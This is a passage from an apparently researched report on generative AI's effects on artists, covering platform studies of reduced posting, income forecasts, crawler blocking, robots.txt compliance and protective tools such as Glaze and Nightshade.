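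AI songs could hurt musicians by winning listeners or by attracting fake plays. Streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for real artists, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. According to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, AI tracks had grown to more than 44% of daily deliveries to Deezer by April 2026 but received only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer judged about 85% of those streams fraudulent and did not pay for them, so real listening to AI tracks was still below 0.5% of the total. Services that don't detect fake streams may be losing more to fraud.

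Forecasts are much gloomier. A study commissioned by CISAC, the international body for royalty-collecting societies, estimated that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028, according to GEMA's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*. The study also projected that the annual market for AI-generated music and audiovisual content would grow from €3 billion to €64 billion. UNESCO likewise projects significant income losses for artists by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026).

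Campaigners sometimes quote forecasts of lost income as if the losses had already happened. Music Week's *CISAC* reports CISAC's warning that unlicensed AI could divert up to 25% of creators' royalties, or €8.5 billion a year. But that implies total royalties of €34 billion, more than twice what CISAC's member societies collected in 2024. The estimate must count more than those collections, perhaps including income that creators receive in other ways. CISAC is also campaigning for AI companies to pay for licences, so it benefits from a high number.

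The forecasts compare creators' future income with what they would have earned without AI, so royalties could rise every year and the forecasts could still be right. But for AI songs to take a quarter of musicians' income by 2028, they would have to attract far more listeners than they do now, or replace human-made music in uses that streaming figures don't cover, such as advertisements and background music in shops.

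### Who loses and who gains

The studies conflict on whether skilled artists are safer. The most prolific illustrators on Pixiv cut their output most, and the best-rated freelancers on Upwork lost more work than others in the same occupation. On the stock-image site, the average quality of human-made images rose, and the researchers concluded that the weaker artists had left. Pricing may explain the difference. A highly rated freelancer charges more, so a client saves more by using a generator or hiring a cheaper person who uses one. Every picture on the stock site costs the same, so a good photographer has no price disadvantage there.

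The evidence on beginners is thinner. Teutloff and colleagues found that in freelance work that AI complements, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled workers and fell for novices. Palmedo and colleagues found that in film, music, publishing and broadcasting, more job adverts asking for AI skills were associated with weak or negative employment outcomes for the youngest workers. Neither finding is specific to young illustrators, but both are consistent with the fears of the students and new writers in the interviews.

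Illustrators who joined Pixiv after the launch produced about 90% of its AI pictures. The 23,145 new illustrators who mainly used AI posted about 15 pictures a month each, ten times as many as an established illustrator. In roughly the first three months after upload, AI illustrations averaged 63 new bookmarks a month, against 75 for other illustrations. But because they posted so many more pictures, AI users could easily collect more bookmarks in total than an established illustrator.

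Buyers also gained. Goldberg found that the average quality of images on the stock site rose by 10%, using a measure based on predicted sales, and customers bought many more of them. The site gained too, since it takes a share of each sale. This is strong evidence, but only for one marketplace where labels were compulsory and buyers mostly wanted a picture to go with an article or pamphlet.

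## Platform studies: do artists post less when AI arrives

Artists post less on sites that embrace AI. After DeviantArt launched an image generator in November 2022, its digital artists posted about 21% fewer works. Uploads to the Chinese site Lofter fell by as much as 45% after a similar launch. After the free stock site Unsplash put some photographers' pictures into an AI training dataset, those photographers uploaded around 40% fewer new ones. Uploads rose on Graffiti Kingdom, another Chinese site, after it banned AI art.

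This is the best evidence that opposition to AI changes what people share as well as what they tell interviewers. But much of the effect seems limited to the site that offended them. Researchers studying DeviantArt and Unsplash also checked Instagram and found no clear fall in posting there.

### DeviantArt's launch of DreamUp

DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest art-sharing sites, had more than 75 million registered members in 2023. Artists sell downloads and commissions there, and game and animation companies use it to recruit. On 11 November 2022, the site launched DreamUp, an image generator based on Stable Diffusion. According to *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024), DeviantArt opted every member's work in to AI training by default, then changed the default two days later. Many members closed their accounts or stopped posting.

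The company disputes part of this account. DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp* states that the company never added members' pictures to DreamUp or to anyone else's model, although outside developers had already trained on pictures from the site without its consent. At launch, artists could opt out of having their work train later versions. Popular Science's *DeviantArt’s AI image generator aims to give more power to artists* reports that DreamUp would also refuse requests for the style of artists who opted out. Whose account is right matters little for Lin's purposes, because artists responded to what they believed the site was doing.

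Lin compared how two groups of members posted from January 2021 to December 2023. The 4,388 digital artists drew in programs such as Photoshop, often dragons and other fantasy subjects that a generator can easily imitate. The 559 craft artists posted photographs of jewellery, dolls and woodwork they had made by hand. Before the launch, the two groups' posting had followed similar trends.

Lin left out anyone who had tagged a work as AI-made. Artists could have hidden their use of AI, but DeviantArt's own AI label, which relies on data stored in the image file, appeared on work by only four of about 8,000 artists who had not disclosed any.

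### From a coefficient of −0.24 to a fall of 21%

A made-up example shows how difference-in-differences produces a figure like 21%. Suppose craft artists posted an average of 2.0 works a month before the launch and 2.2 after it, while digital artists went from 1.5 to 1.3. Craft output rose by 10%, so without the launch digital artists should have reached about 1.65. They posted 1.3, which is 21% less, and that gap is the estimated effect of the launch.

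Lin did the same for thousands of artists at once, with a model that allows for each artist's usual output and for busy and quiet months:

log(expected posts) = artist's usual level + month's level + β

The last term, β, applies only to digital artists after the launch. Lin estimated it at −0.24. Because the model uses logarithms, this means multiplying the expected number of posts by exp(−0.24), or 0.79. Digital artists therefore posted 21% fewer works than they otherwise would have. Before the launch they had averaged 1.43 works a month, so the typical loss was about one picture every three months.

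The estimate is fairly uncertain, with a margin of error from a fall of about 6% to one of about 34%. Lin's other calculations, some of which limited the influence of the most prolific artists, gave falls between 10% and 19%.

Craft artists posted slightly more after the launch, perhaps to get noticed among all the new AI pictures, and this makes the fall in digital artists' posting look bigger. But Lin began collecting data about ten months after the launch, so the data leave out artists who had already deleted their accounts. Lin therefore thinks the true fall was larger than 21%.

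### The same artists on Instagram

Artists who lose heart or take jobs outside art have less work to post on any site, while those moving to another site post more there. To see which was happening, Lin looked at 1,467 of the artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. Digital artists in this group cut their DeviantArt posts by 24% compared with craft artists. Their Instagram posts fell by only 6%, which could easily be chance.

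The most likely explanation is that they were still making as much art but leaving some of it off DeviantArt. This is a limited form of withholding, because a picture on Instagram is still visible to other artists and perhaps to scrapers.

The Instagram result does not rule out a fall of up to 18%. Lin also did not track other sites. About half of the artists with accounts elsewhere were on Twitter, and some may have moved their posts there.

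Lin also tested whether artists were keeping back their best work by matching pictures across the two sites by title, description, date and tags. The matches were correct in 85% of 150 cases checked by hand. Before the launch, pictures that a digital artist posted on both sites had about 9% more Instagram likes than those the artist posted only on Instagram, so artists were choosing their stronger work for DeviantArt. The gap did not change measurably after the launch. Artists with the most downloads in 2020 also did not cut back noticeably more than those with the fewest. Lin suggests that artists still wanted to show what they could do on a site where people might hire them.

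### Two Chinese sites with opposite policies

In early 2023, two Chinese art sites took opposite positions on AI within two weeks of each other. Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, studied how members reacted.

The study's online appendix, *Platform AI Policies*, describes the events. On 22 February Graffiti Kingdom, a drawing community, banned AI-generated art and said it would review earlier uploads and punish offenders. On 6 March Lofter, a larger site popular with fan artists, opened a "Profile Picture Generator" that made images from text prompts. Lofter insisted that it had built the tool from open-source data and not from members' work, but members were still angry. The company restricted the tool to profile pictures the next day, and on 8 March it announced that it had taken the tool offline. It apologised twice that month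 and promised a plan to protect creators.

Each policy affected every member at once, so the researchers had no obvious comparison group like DeviantArt's craft artists. Instead, they compared members at the same stage of their time on the site. For example, they compared people who had joined Lofter 12 months before the launch with people who had joined 15 to 19 months before it. For the earlier joiners, they used activity from a year into their membership, when the site had no generator. The main analysis covered 140,061 creators on Lofter and 24,178 on Graffiti Kingdom.

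The table converts the researchers' coefficients into percentages in the same way as Lin's −0.24.

| Month after the policy | Change in uploads on Lofter | Change in uploads on Graffiti Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| First | −23% | +19% |
| Second | −45% | +13% |
| Third | −44% | −7% (could be chance) |

Lofter's uploads were still down six months later. For that longer period, the researchers used a different scale, adding one to each person's uploads before taking the logarithm, because zero has no logarithm. This makes the percentages smaller, so that a drop from one upload a month to none counts as a fall of only half. On this scale, uploads on Lofter were down 11% in the second month and 7% in the sixth, so about a third of the effect had worn off. Graffiti Kingdom's gain was 2% to 3% in each of the six months.

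The decline on Lofter is therefore much better established than the rise on Graffiti Kingdom. Fu (2026), summarising the study at a research forum in March, claimed only that activity rose "at least in the short term". Some of the rise may also have come from people annoyed with Lofter who posted on Graffiti Kingdom instead.

The two groups reached the same stage of membership in different months, so the effects of other events in March 2023 could be mistaken for the effect of the generator. The researchers looked at five competing Chinese sites and found no AI announcements during the period. The results from the two sites also make general news about AI a less likely explanation, because it would probably have pushed both in the same direction.

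On Lofter, creators cut back their posting the most if they were popular, also posted on other sites, or disliked AI. People with accounts elsewhere can leave more easily. The result for popular creators seems to conflict with Lin's finding that better artists did not withhold more, but Lin studied only artists whose work DeviantArt had featured in its front section, so even the weakest were fairly accomplished.

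The researchers also used an OpenAI model to find Lofter posts that opposed AI art and extract the reasons. The three main concerns were replacement by AI, the poor quality of its output and copyright infringement. Eleven students from Chinese art academies labelled about 100 posts for each step, and the model agreed with their majority on the main reason 81% of the time. The members who wrote these posts may not be the same people who stopped uploading.

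Huang and colleagues conclude that members were responding to what the policies implied about their future on the site. The timing supports this, because a tool that lasted about two days can't have taken much of anyone's audience. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that people judge from such decisions how much a company will value their skills.

### Photographers whose pictures Unsplash released

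Unsplash is a site where photographers let people use their pictures for free. In the summer of 2020, it released a dataset of 25,000 of these pictures for AI training, including commercial uses. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with those who did not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release.

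The paper has since been revised, and Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, summarises the results in *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. Affected photographers uploaded around 40% fewer new pictures than the others and were significantly more likely to leave the platform. The reaction was stronger among professionals than casual contributors, and among people with more pictures in the dataset. The gap widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out and far more people learned what image generators could do.

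This is the cleanest comparison of the group. Both sets of photographers used the same site under the same rules and faced the same competition from AI, so competition can't easily explain why one set cut back more. There was also hardly any competition from AI in 2020, because the public did not yet have good image generators. The main weakness is that photographers outside the dataset may also have disliked the release. If some of them cut back because of it, the true effect on uploads is larger than 40%.

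These photographers had already agreed to give their pictures away and were happy for bloggers to use them without paying, but many objected when the site handed their work to AI developers. Many artists in Lovato and colleagues' survey likewise cared more about who profited from training than about being paid.

Affected photographers were also three times as likely as the others to join Unsplash+, a paid service that does not allow AI training on its pictures. The ban probably mattered, because pay alone would have attracted the unaffected photographers too, though some may have joined mainly for the money. A site can apparently keep some of its contributors by offering terms they can accept.

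As on DeviantArt, the researchers found no significant change in these photographers' Instagram activity. Unfortunately, nobody asked them for their reasons.

### Protest, fear of copying or a lost audience

Artists might post less to protest against a site, because they fear that AI will copy their work, or because they have lost the viewers who made posting worthwhile. Each reason should show up differently in the data.

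If AI were crowding artists out, their audiences should shrink whatever the site's policy. Kim and colleagues found this on Pixiv, where illustrators lost bookmarks and cut uploads most in the franchises that had received large numbers of AI pictures. On DeviantArt, Lin found no reliable decline in views, downloads, favourites or comments per work compared with craft artists.

Some crowding out is still possible there. By my reading of Lin's margin of error, favourites per work could have fallen by as much as a fifth. A different calculation put the fall at 22%, though Lin attributes that to a few hugely popular works. Still, artists discouraged by competition should also have posted less on Instagram, where AI pictures were appearing too.

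If artists were acting out of fear of copying, we would expect them to protect their work everywhere, starting with the best of it. The DeviantArt artists did neither. Fear of copying fits the Unsplash photographers better, since those with more pictures in the dataset reacted more and many moved to a service that forbids training. But they kept using Instagram, where a scraper might also find their pictures.

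Artists may hold work back where they have the least to lose, which would reconcile these findings. A professional who gets most of her clients through Instagram may fear scrapers there just as much but be unable to leave without losing those clients. DeviantArt is easier to give up, especially for someone with a following elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found that members with accounts on several sites cut back most, which supports this explanation.

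If artists are protesting, they should post less on the site that caused the offence, and the protest may continue after the site gives in. DeviantArt and Lofter fit this pattern well. In Dazed's *‘I feel betrayed’*, an artist who deleted everything from DeviantArt said the site "seemingly had no respect for its core users". Lin interprets the fall more cautiously. The 2024 paper puts copyright concerns first, while Lin's 2025 slides on the study attribute the fall to anger or fear of future competition.

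The best explanation is therefore protest on DeviantArt and Lofter, objection to training on Unsplash, and crowding out on Pixiv. These motives overlap. For example, an illustrator can be furious with DeviantArt because she expects its generator to take her clients, and the three concerns in the Lofter posts mix worries about jobs, quality and copying.

Why artists post less matters to the people running the sites. Better consent rules would do little for artists who have lost their viewers to AI. The rules might win back artists who are protesting, but probably not quickly, since Lofter dropped its generator within days and its members were still posting less six months later.

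### Artists and years the studies miss

Lin's sample over-represents successful artists. It includes only artists who had stayed active and whose work had appeared before 2021 in DeviantArt's featured section, which takes about 10 to 20 works a day. The digital artists had about 6,600 followers on average. A beginner with 30 followers has less to lose by leaving, but also less reason to expect AI imitations of her work. The Instagram comparison is even narrower because it covers only artists with business or professional accounts.

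The Lofter study covers creators who used the tag "painting" at any time from 2020 to 2023, and most of them posted very little. In 95% of the monthly records, the creator uploaded nothing. The percentage drop for such a group can be large even if the typical creator posts only a picture or two less, so Lofter's 45% drop does not mean that Chinese artists were twice as angry as those on DeviantArt.

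Each study also follows one site's policy, and the researchers could not see everything artists did in response. An artist who moved to a private chat group would look the same in the data as one who stopped sharing. Upload counts don't show whether artists who kept posting ran their pictures through tools meant to block copying.

The biggest limitation of these studies may be their age. The Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom estimates cover the six months after each policy, and Lin's data end in December 2023. Image generators are far better now, and many artists have got used to them, as the Chinese painters in Meng and colleagues' study did. A site that launched a generator today might therefore lose fewer artists, partly because those most likely to leave have already gone. Or it might lose more, because more artists have now seen their income fall.

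### What other artists lose

Artists learn by looking at each other's work, which economists call a knowledge spillover. The 21% fall on DeviantArt means roughly 1,300 fewer pictures a month from the 4,388 digital artists Lin studied.

Pictures remained plentiful overall. About 11% of the featured artists had adopted AI, and they posted 55% to 60% more after the launch. New members who used AI posted far more, and those who joined in August 2023 averaged around 1,500 works a month over their first three months. One of them could therefore add more pictures than all 4,388 digital artists held back. Viewers downloaded the newcomers' work less often. A student studying how painters handle light or fabric would have had fewer handmade examples and many more generated ones to search through.

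Other artists could still find many of the missing pictures if they were posted on Instagram, but the loss is greater if they were not. Among the artists in Lin's main comparison, 77% listed an account on another site, and the rest may have had nowhere else to post. DeviantArt also lets artists offer high-resolution downloads, which show brushwork that a small picture on a phone does not.

The Unsplash study comes closest to measuring what is lost when artists post less. It estimates that, over three years, releasing the dataset reduced the variety of new images on the site by around 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. Judging by their keywords, affected photographers who stayed also began uploading pictures more like those already there. These effects are much smaller than the 40% fall in uploads. Other photographers were still adding pictures, and a similar picture can often replace a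 missing one.

Lin relies on other fields for evidence that access to existing work affects later work. When the United States let publishers reprint German science books during the Second World War, researchers cited those books more. Wikipedia editors were more likely to cite old baseball magazines whose copyright had expired. After inventors patented a discovery, other scientists cited it less. These examples make it plausible that withholding art slows other artists down, but artists don't cite the pictures they learned from, so nobody can count that influence in the same way. Lin leaves open whether withholding will make artists less productive.

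The harm to AI developers is probably smaller for now. DeviantArt already held more than 550 million works in 2023, and developers with a copy of the archive keep it even if its artists stop posting. Withholding can deprive them only of new work, which other artists lose too. None of these studies counted tutorials or videos of work in progress, so they can't show whether artists have also become less willing to teach.

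## Holding back work and technique: tools, locked archives and private sharing

Most professional artists need to be online because clients find them there. In the survey for *Glaze*, more than 95% of artists posted their work online. Of those, 53% had already posted less or taken work down because of AI mimicry, or expected to. More than half of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers. Many artists have therefore looked for ways to show work to people while keeping it from AI companies.

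### Asking crawlers to stay away

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Site owners can use a text file called robots.txt to tell specific crawlers which parts of a site not to fetch. An illustrator could let Google's search crawler fetch everything but tell GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site.

The file can't stop a crawler whose developer ignores it. The owner also has to know each crawler's name. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 crawler names linked to AI. Some of these crawlers gather training data, some fetch a page when a chatbot user asks about it, and others build an index for AI search engines. An artist might want to let in the search crawlers, which could bring visitors, but keep out the ones that collect training data.

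A *NoAI tag* is a machine-readable request that AI crawlers not use a page or image for training. DeviantArt proposed it in 2022. A site's developer adds "noai" to the page's code, or "noimageai" to cover only its images. The tag suits artists better than robots.txt in one way, because crawlers can still read the page and the request covers only training. But hardly any sites have adopted it. Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular websites of October 2024 and found "noai" on 17 and "noimageai" on 16.

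Other schemes have followed. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, created a line for robots.txt that gives separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). IPTC, which sets technical standards for news publishers, recommends thirteen opt-out techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Unlike a newspaper, an illustrator who works alone probably can't pay somebody to keep up with all thirteen.

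### Refusing crawlers entry

With active blocking, the website, or a service such as Cloudflare that stands in front of it, recognises a crawler by its name, internet address or behaviour and refuses to send the page. This does not depend on the crawler's operator choosing to comply. The site or service may instead send an error message, a puzzle meant for humans or fake content.

Blocking fails if a crawler passes for an ordinary browser. When a company uses one crawler for several purposes, blocking it also stops all of them. Google's crawler feeds its search engine, so an artist who blocks it may disappear from search results. To stay in the results and opt out of training, she has to add a special Google entry to robots.txt, which only makes a request and doesn't block anything.

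Liu and colleagues estimated that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites were actively blocking two of Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024. Only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so counting robots.txt files alone misses a lot of blocking. Cloudflare offered a one-click block at the time, but only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites they could assess had turned it on.

In July 2025 Cloudflare moved to block AI crawlers by default, which covers site owners who have never heard of the setting. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) gives Cloudflare figures that help explain why. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Artists used to accept crawling because it brought people to their portfolios, but AI crawlers bring very few.

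### What artists want and what they control

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists who share work online. They describe the group as professional artists, though only two-thirds of respondents called themselves that, while 87% earned some money from art. Illustration was the most common kind of work, and more than half of respondents lived in North America.

Almost all respondents (97%) wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, most often because they wanted to protect their work, had not consented or had not been paid. Five thought a block might also help them in court. Yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

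After reading a short explanation of robots.txt, 75% of the newcomers said they would probably use it. The explanation, which the researchers wrote with help from ChatGPT, may have influenced their answers. It called the file "an easy way for artists to protect their work" and a possible "quick win", though it also warned that some companies ignore it. Even so, 77% of the newcomers doubted that AI companies would comply. One asked why companies undeterred by copyright would respect "a polite notice on a website".

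Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine had no control over the file.

Researchers examined 1,182 artists' websites listed by the Concept Art Association and an American animation union. More than three-quarters ran on one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and no artist in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a switch to block AI crawlers, but only 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned it on. Carbonmade, a portfolio service, blocked them on every site it hosted.

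Indifference is an unlikely explanation, because the Concept Art Association had raised more than $200,000 to fight AI art. Squarespace promised customers who used the switch that their sites "won't be scanned to train AI models", but the switch only added ten crawler names to robots.txt, so some artists who used it probably thought they were safer than they were. ArtStation, which hosted about a fifth of the artists' sites, did not bar AI crawlers in its robots.txt file at the time. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, reports that protection against AI training is becoming its default.

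In the survey, 83% of the artists had taken some action in response to AI. UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?* reports that 60% had cut back on what they shared online and 51% posted only low-resolution images. If those percentages refer only to the artists who had taken action, as the order of the questions suggests, the shares of all respondents would be about 50% and 42%. The possible actions included learning to use AI tools, so the 83% may include a few artists who adapted to AI rather than resisting it.

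### Do crawlers comply?

In one study, researchers set up two websites whose robots.txt files told AI crawlers to keep out, then recorded every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited on their own. Seven obeyed the file, including the ones OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl use to collect training data. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but copied the pages anyway. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file.

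Compliance was much worse among the small apps that outside developers had built for ChatGPT. The researchers asked these apps to open the forbidden pages and identified 23 separate crawlers behind them. Twenty never checked robots.txt, and only one properly read and obeyed it.

The artists were therefore too pessimistic about the big companies' training crawlers, at least those that identify themselves. The test would miss crawlers that give false names. Many of the 24 names on the researchers' list never appeared, so the study could not test whether those crawlers comply.

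Compliance can also change. ChatGPT's page fetcher obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it directly in November 2024. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that by August 2026 it was reaching sites that disallowed it. According to OpenAI's documentation, robots.txt may not apply when a user asks for the page. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, puts the share of AI fetchers in Europe that ignored the file at 15%.

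None of these measures can recover work that developers have already copied. They also don't protect copies on other websites, so a fan who reposts an illustration on an unprotected site undoes the artist's precautions.

### How much of the web now restricts AI crawlers

Many popular sites added AI crawlers to robots.txt in late 2023, soon after OpenAI announced the names of its crawlers. The number of sites doing so then grew more slowly. Four newer counts use different samples. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the top million sites, and AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the top 10,000. Zyte, which published *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), sells web scraping. IPTC tracks its own selection of sites.

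| Count | Sites | Restriction in robots.txt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Web Crawler Restrictions* | Top million, August–September 2025 | GPTBot fully barred | 10.6% |
| *Web Crawler Restrictions* | Top thousand, same period | GPTBot fully barred | 25.2% |
| AnswerIndex | 6,368 of the top 10,000, November 2026 | GPTBot barred | 16.8% |
| Zyte | Top landing pages, 2026 | Any AI crawler barred by name | 12.7% |
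| IPTC | Sites that IPTC tracks | Common Crawl's crawler barred | 41.3% |

Big sites restrict AI crawlers more often than small ones, and IPTC's high figure probably reflects publishers' interests. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2%, because it had counted 715 sites that denied it access to their robots.txt files as blocking every crawler. Four days later it corrected the figure to 16.8%, which could be too low because some of those sites may well block AI crawlers.

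Zyte also reports that another 27.2% of sites block all bots, which would mean that nearly four in ten effectively block AI. But Liu and colleagues found rules blocking all bots on fewer than 2% of popular sites in 2024. The figures may differ because Zyte counts sites that close only some of their pages to bots.

By October 2024, however, 484 of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues followed, including The New Yorker's, had removed restrictions on GPTBot, many after their owners signed licensing deals with OpenAI. A publisher can use a block to bargain and lift it for a fee. The artists in the survey had no comparable offer, and most could not have blocked crawlers themselves anyway.

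### What Glaze and Nightshade do to a picture

With Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, artists still publish their pictures but first make small changes intended to mislead any model that trains on them.

The program begins by choosing a style quite unlike the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's. It makes a temporary copy of her picture in that style, with the same subject and layout. It then searches for slight changes to the original that make an image model's internal description of it resemble the description of the Van Gogh copy. In the researchers' notation, it looks for the change δ that achieves

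minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture, T is the chosen style and Ω(x, T) is the temporary copy. Φ is the part of an image model that turns a picture into numbers, and Dist measures how far apart two such sets of numbers are. p limits how visible the changes can be. The original and the copy have the same subject, so they differ mostly in style, and Glaze's changes concentrate there. A mimic who fine-tunes a model on the protected pictures should get images closer to Van Gogh's style than to the artist's.

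The researchers tested the tool with more than 1,100 members of the art community, who compared an artist's real pictures with a model's imitations and judged how well the protection had worked. For four working artists who had lent unpublished pictures, participants rated the protection successful 94% of the time, against under 5% when the model had trained on unprotected pictures. When an artist could protect only a quarter of the work, the figure was still 87%. Over 92% of participants thought the tool's changes were small enough not to spoil the value of their art, and 88% wanted to use it.

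These people were sympathetic judges, recruited through artists' networks and with the help of campaigners against AI art, and they rated imitations of just 13 artists, nine of them historical. A separate check, less open to this bias, used software to sort the imitations by genre, and it also showed that Glaze had pushed nearly all of them out of the artist's own genre. Both tests used models from 2022. Later research showed that this kind of protection is weaker than these results suggested, and Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* describes a newer version with changes to resist a new attack.

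Nightshade, a tool from the same laboratory, alters pictures so that a model misidentifies their subjects. A motorcycle might register as a coffee mug. If developers train a model on enough of these pictures, it starts to produce the wrong things. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, said in a talk reported in University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* that a model becomes useless once 500 prompts have been poisoned. This is Zhao's claim about his own tool, and a developer who filters out altered pictures would avoid the damage.

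Glaze is meant to protect the person who uses it. Nightshade mainly penalises companies that train without permission, so each artist who uses it helps all the others a little. One of the queer artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* liked poisoning because a damaged model might make stranger and more interesting pictures, an effect the tool's makers probably didn't intend. Type designers have since tried something similar for text. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to spoil unauthorised training.

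### How many artists use these tools

Zhao counts almost seven million downloads of Glaze since March 2023, and DevX's *University of Chicago lab protects artists* gives more than 1.6 million for Nightshade. Downloads don't measure how many artists use the tools, because artists download new versions and install the programs on more than one computer, and hobbyists use them too. The *Glaze* paper put the number of independent artists worldwide in the hundreds of thousands.

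Many artists also struggled to run the program, which took over seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor in the original tests. The team therefore added a free web version for people with limited equipment, according to Fu's article for the university's computer science department.

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 71% of the artists who had taken action used Glaze, or about 120 of the 203 surveyed. This figure is probably too high for artists in general, because some of the researchers had created Glaze and recruited through professional networks where it was already well known.

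### Smaller pictures, members' pages and Cara

Posting a low-resolution copy is the simplest precaution, but it probably protects better against people who print stolen pictures on T-shirts than against AI developers. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on pictures 512 pixels wide, and a picture that looks decent on a phone is usually larger than that.

Requiring a login or payment to view a page keeps out crawlers that see only what an anonymous visitor sees, but it also keeps out most potential clients. Many artists therefore post a small or unfinished version publicly and reserve the full picture for subscribers, a practice older than generative AI. Nobody seems to have measured how many artists have moved work behind a paywall because of AI, and the survey by Liu and colleagues did not list this as an answer.

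Other artists move to sites such as Cara, a portfolio and social network founded by the photographer Jingna Zhang. Cara does not accept AI-generated pictures in portfolios and automatically adds NoAI tags to members' posts. In June 2024, when word spread that Meta would train AI on public Instagram and Facebook posts, Cara grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in a week, according to press reports.

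Some of the artists surveyed by Liu and colleagues had replaced Instagram with Cara, and artists are still leaving Meta's sites. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) carries a CNN report from November, based on interviews with over a dozen artists. The interviews don't establish how common this is. Artists who leave also risk losing work, because an art director who hires through Instagram may never look at Cara, where much of the audience is other artists.

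The most complete form of withholding is to show work only to people one knows. The potter who told the Carnegie Mellon researchers about sharing art purely "person to person" also feared that a fast fashion brand would steal it, and so might have considered doing this even without AI. It was feasible because the potter was not trying to find customers online.

### Locked and deleted fan fiction

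Fan fiction writers have little income at stake, but they want readers. Some put a note at the top of a story asking people not to use it for AI training. The fan fiction writer in the Carnegie Mellon study did not think the notes would stop anybody.

Writers on the Archive of Our Own can leave a story open to everyone or "lock" it so that only people with an account can see it. The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs the site, learned in late 2022 that Common Crawl had been copying it and added an instruction to robots.txt asking Common Crawl to stop. In 2023 it advised worried writers to lock their stories, but warned that this would not stop every scraper.

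In spring 2025, asking did not stop a user of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, from uploading about 12.6 million works copied from the Archive. The organisation behind the Archive sent a copyright takedown notice and Hugging Face disabled the dataset, though the uploader contested the notice. The dataset contained only publicly visible works, so the lock had protected the stories of writers who used it. There is no good evidence that any company trained a model on this copy.

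Many writers responded by locking their stories, and some deleted theirs, though it is unclear how many did either. The Carnegie Mellon researchers cite others who had already flooded the web with sexually explicit stories, hoping to contaminate training data.

A writer who locks a story loses the readers who browse without an account, who may include nervous newcomers. Deleting it is worse for readers, because even loyal ones lose access, and it does not remove copies that scrapers already hold.

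### Are artists sharing less technique?

There is very little evidence on whether creators are holding back tools and technique. Nobody seems to have compared the number of tutorials, process videos, free brushes or sewing patterns before and after 2022, and the studies of DeviantArt, Lofter and Unsplash counted only finished work.

Liu and colleagues didn't ask artists about teaching in their survey either. They asked whether artists had shared less artwork, removed old pieces or used Glaze. Artists could also describe other responses in their own words, which the researchers grouped into themes such as switching platforms, joining a union and changing career. None of the themes was about withholding lessons. Artists may not have thought to mention it, so this is only weak evidence that they still teach as much as before.

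Suspicion of AI use may lead some artists to show more of their process, though the evidence is slight. The fan fiction writer in the Carnegie Mellon study had heard from friends who now record time-lapse videos of their drawing so that nobody accuses them of using AI. But a time-lapse without commentary teaches much less than a tutorial, and artists can keep the video private until somebody asks for proof.

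An illustrator has little reason to hide digital brushes or an essay on perspective from image generators, which learn mainly from finished pictures. Written instructions are more exposed, because a chatbot can absorb a knitting pattern or a guide to glazing pots and explain it to someone who would otherwise have visited the author's site. If the author stopped writing guides because fewer people read them, they would have been crowded out, and it would be unfair to accuse them of hoarding.

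Something similar has happened among programmers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites where access to ChatGPT was limited. Most people who stopped posting presumably did so because they could ask the chatbot instead, not as a protest. Art may differ, since learners often want to watch a particular artist work.

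### How chefs and magicians guard what they know

Some trades have long protected their knowledge with little help from copyright. Fauchart and von Hippel (2008) studied accomplished French chefs, who can own the wording of a cookbook but have little legal power to stop a rival from cooking the dish.

A study based on interviews and a survey of chefs found three shared rules. A chef should not copy a colleague's new recipe exactly, should not pass on a colleague's secrets without permission, and should credit the person who created an important recipe. Chefs who break these rules lose their colleagues' respect, and colleagues become less willing to answer their questions. The rules let chefs share a good deal, because they can trust the people they tell.

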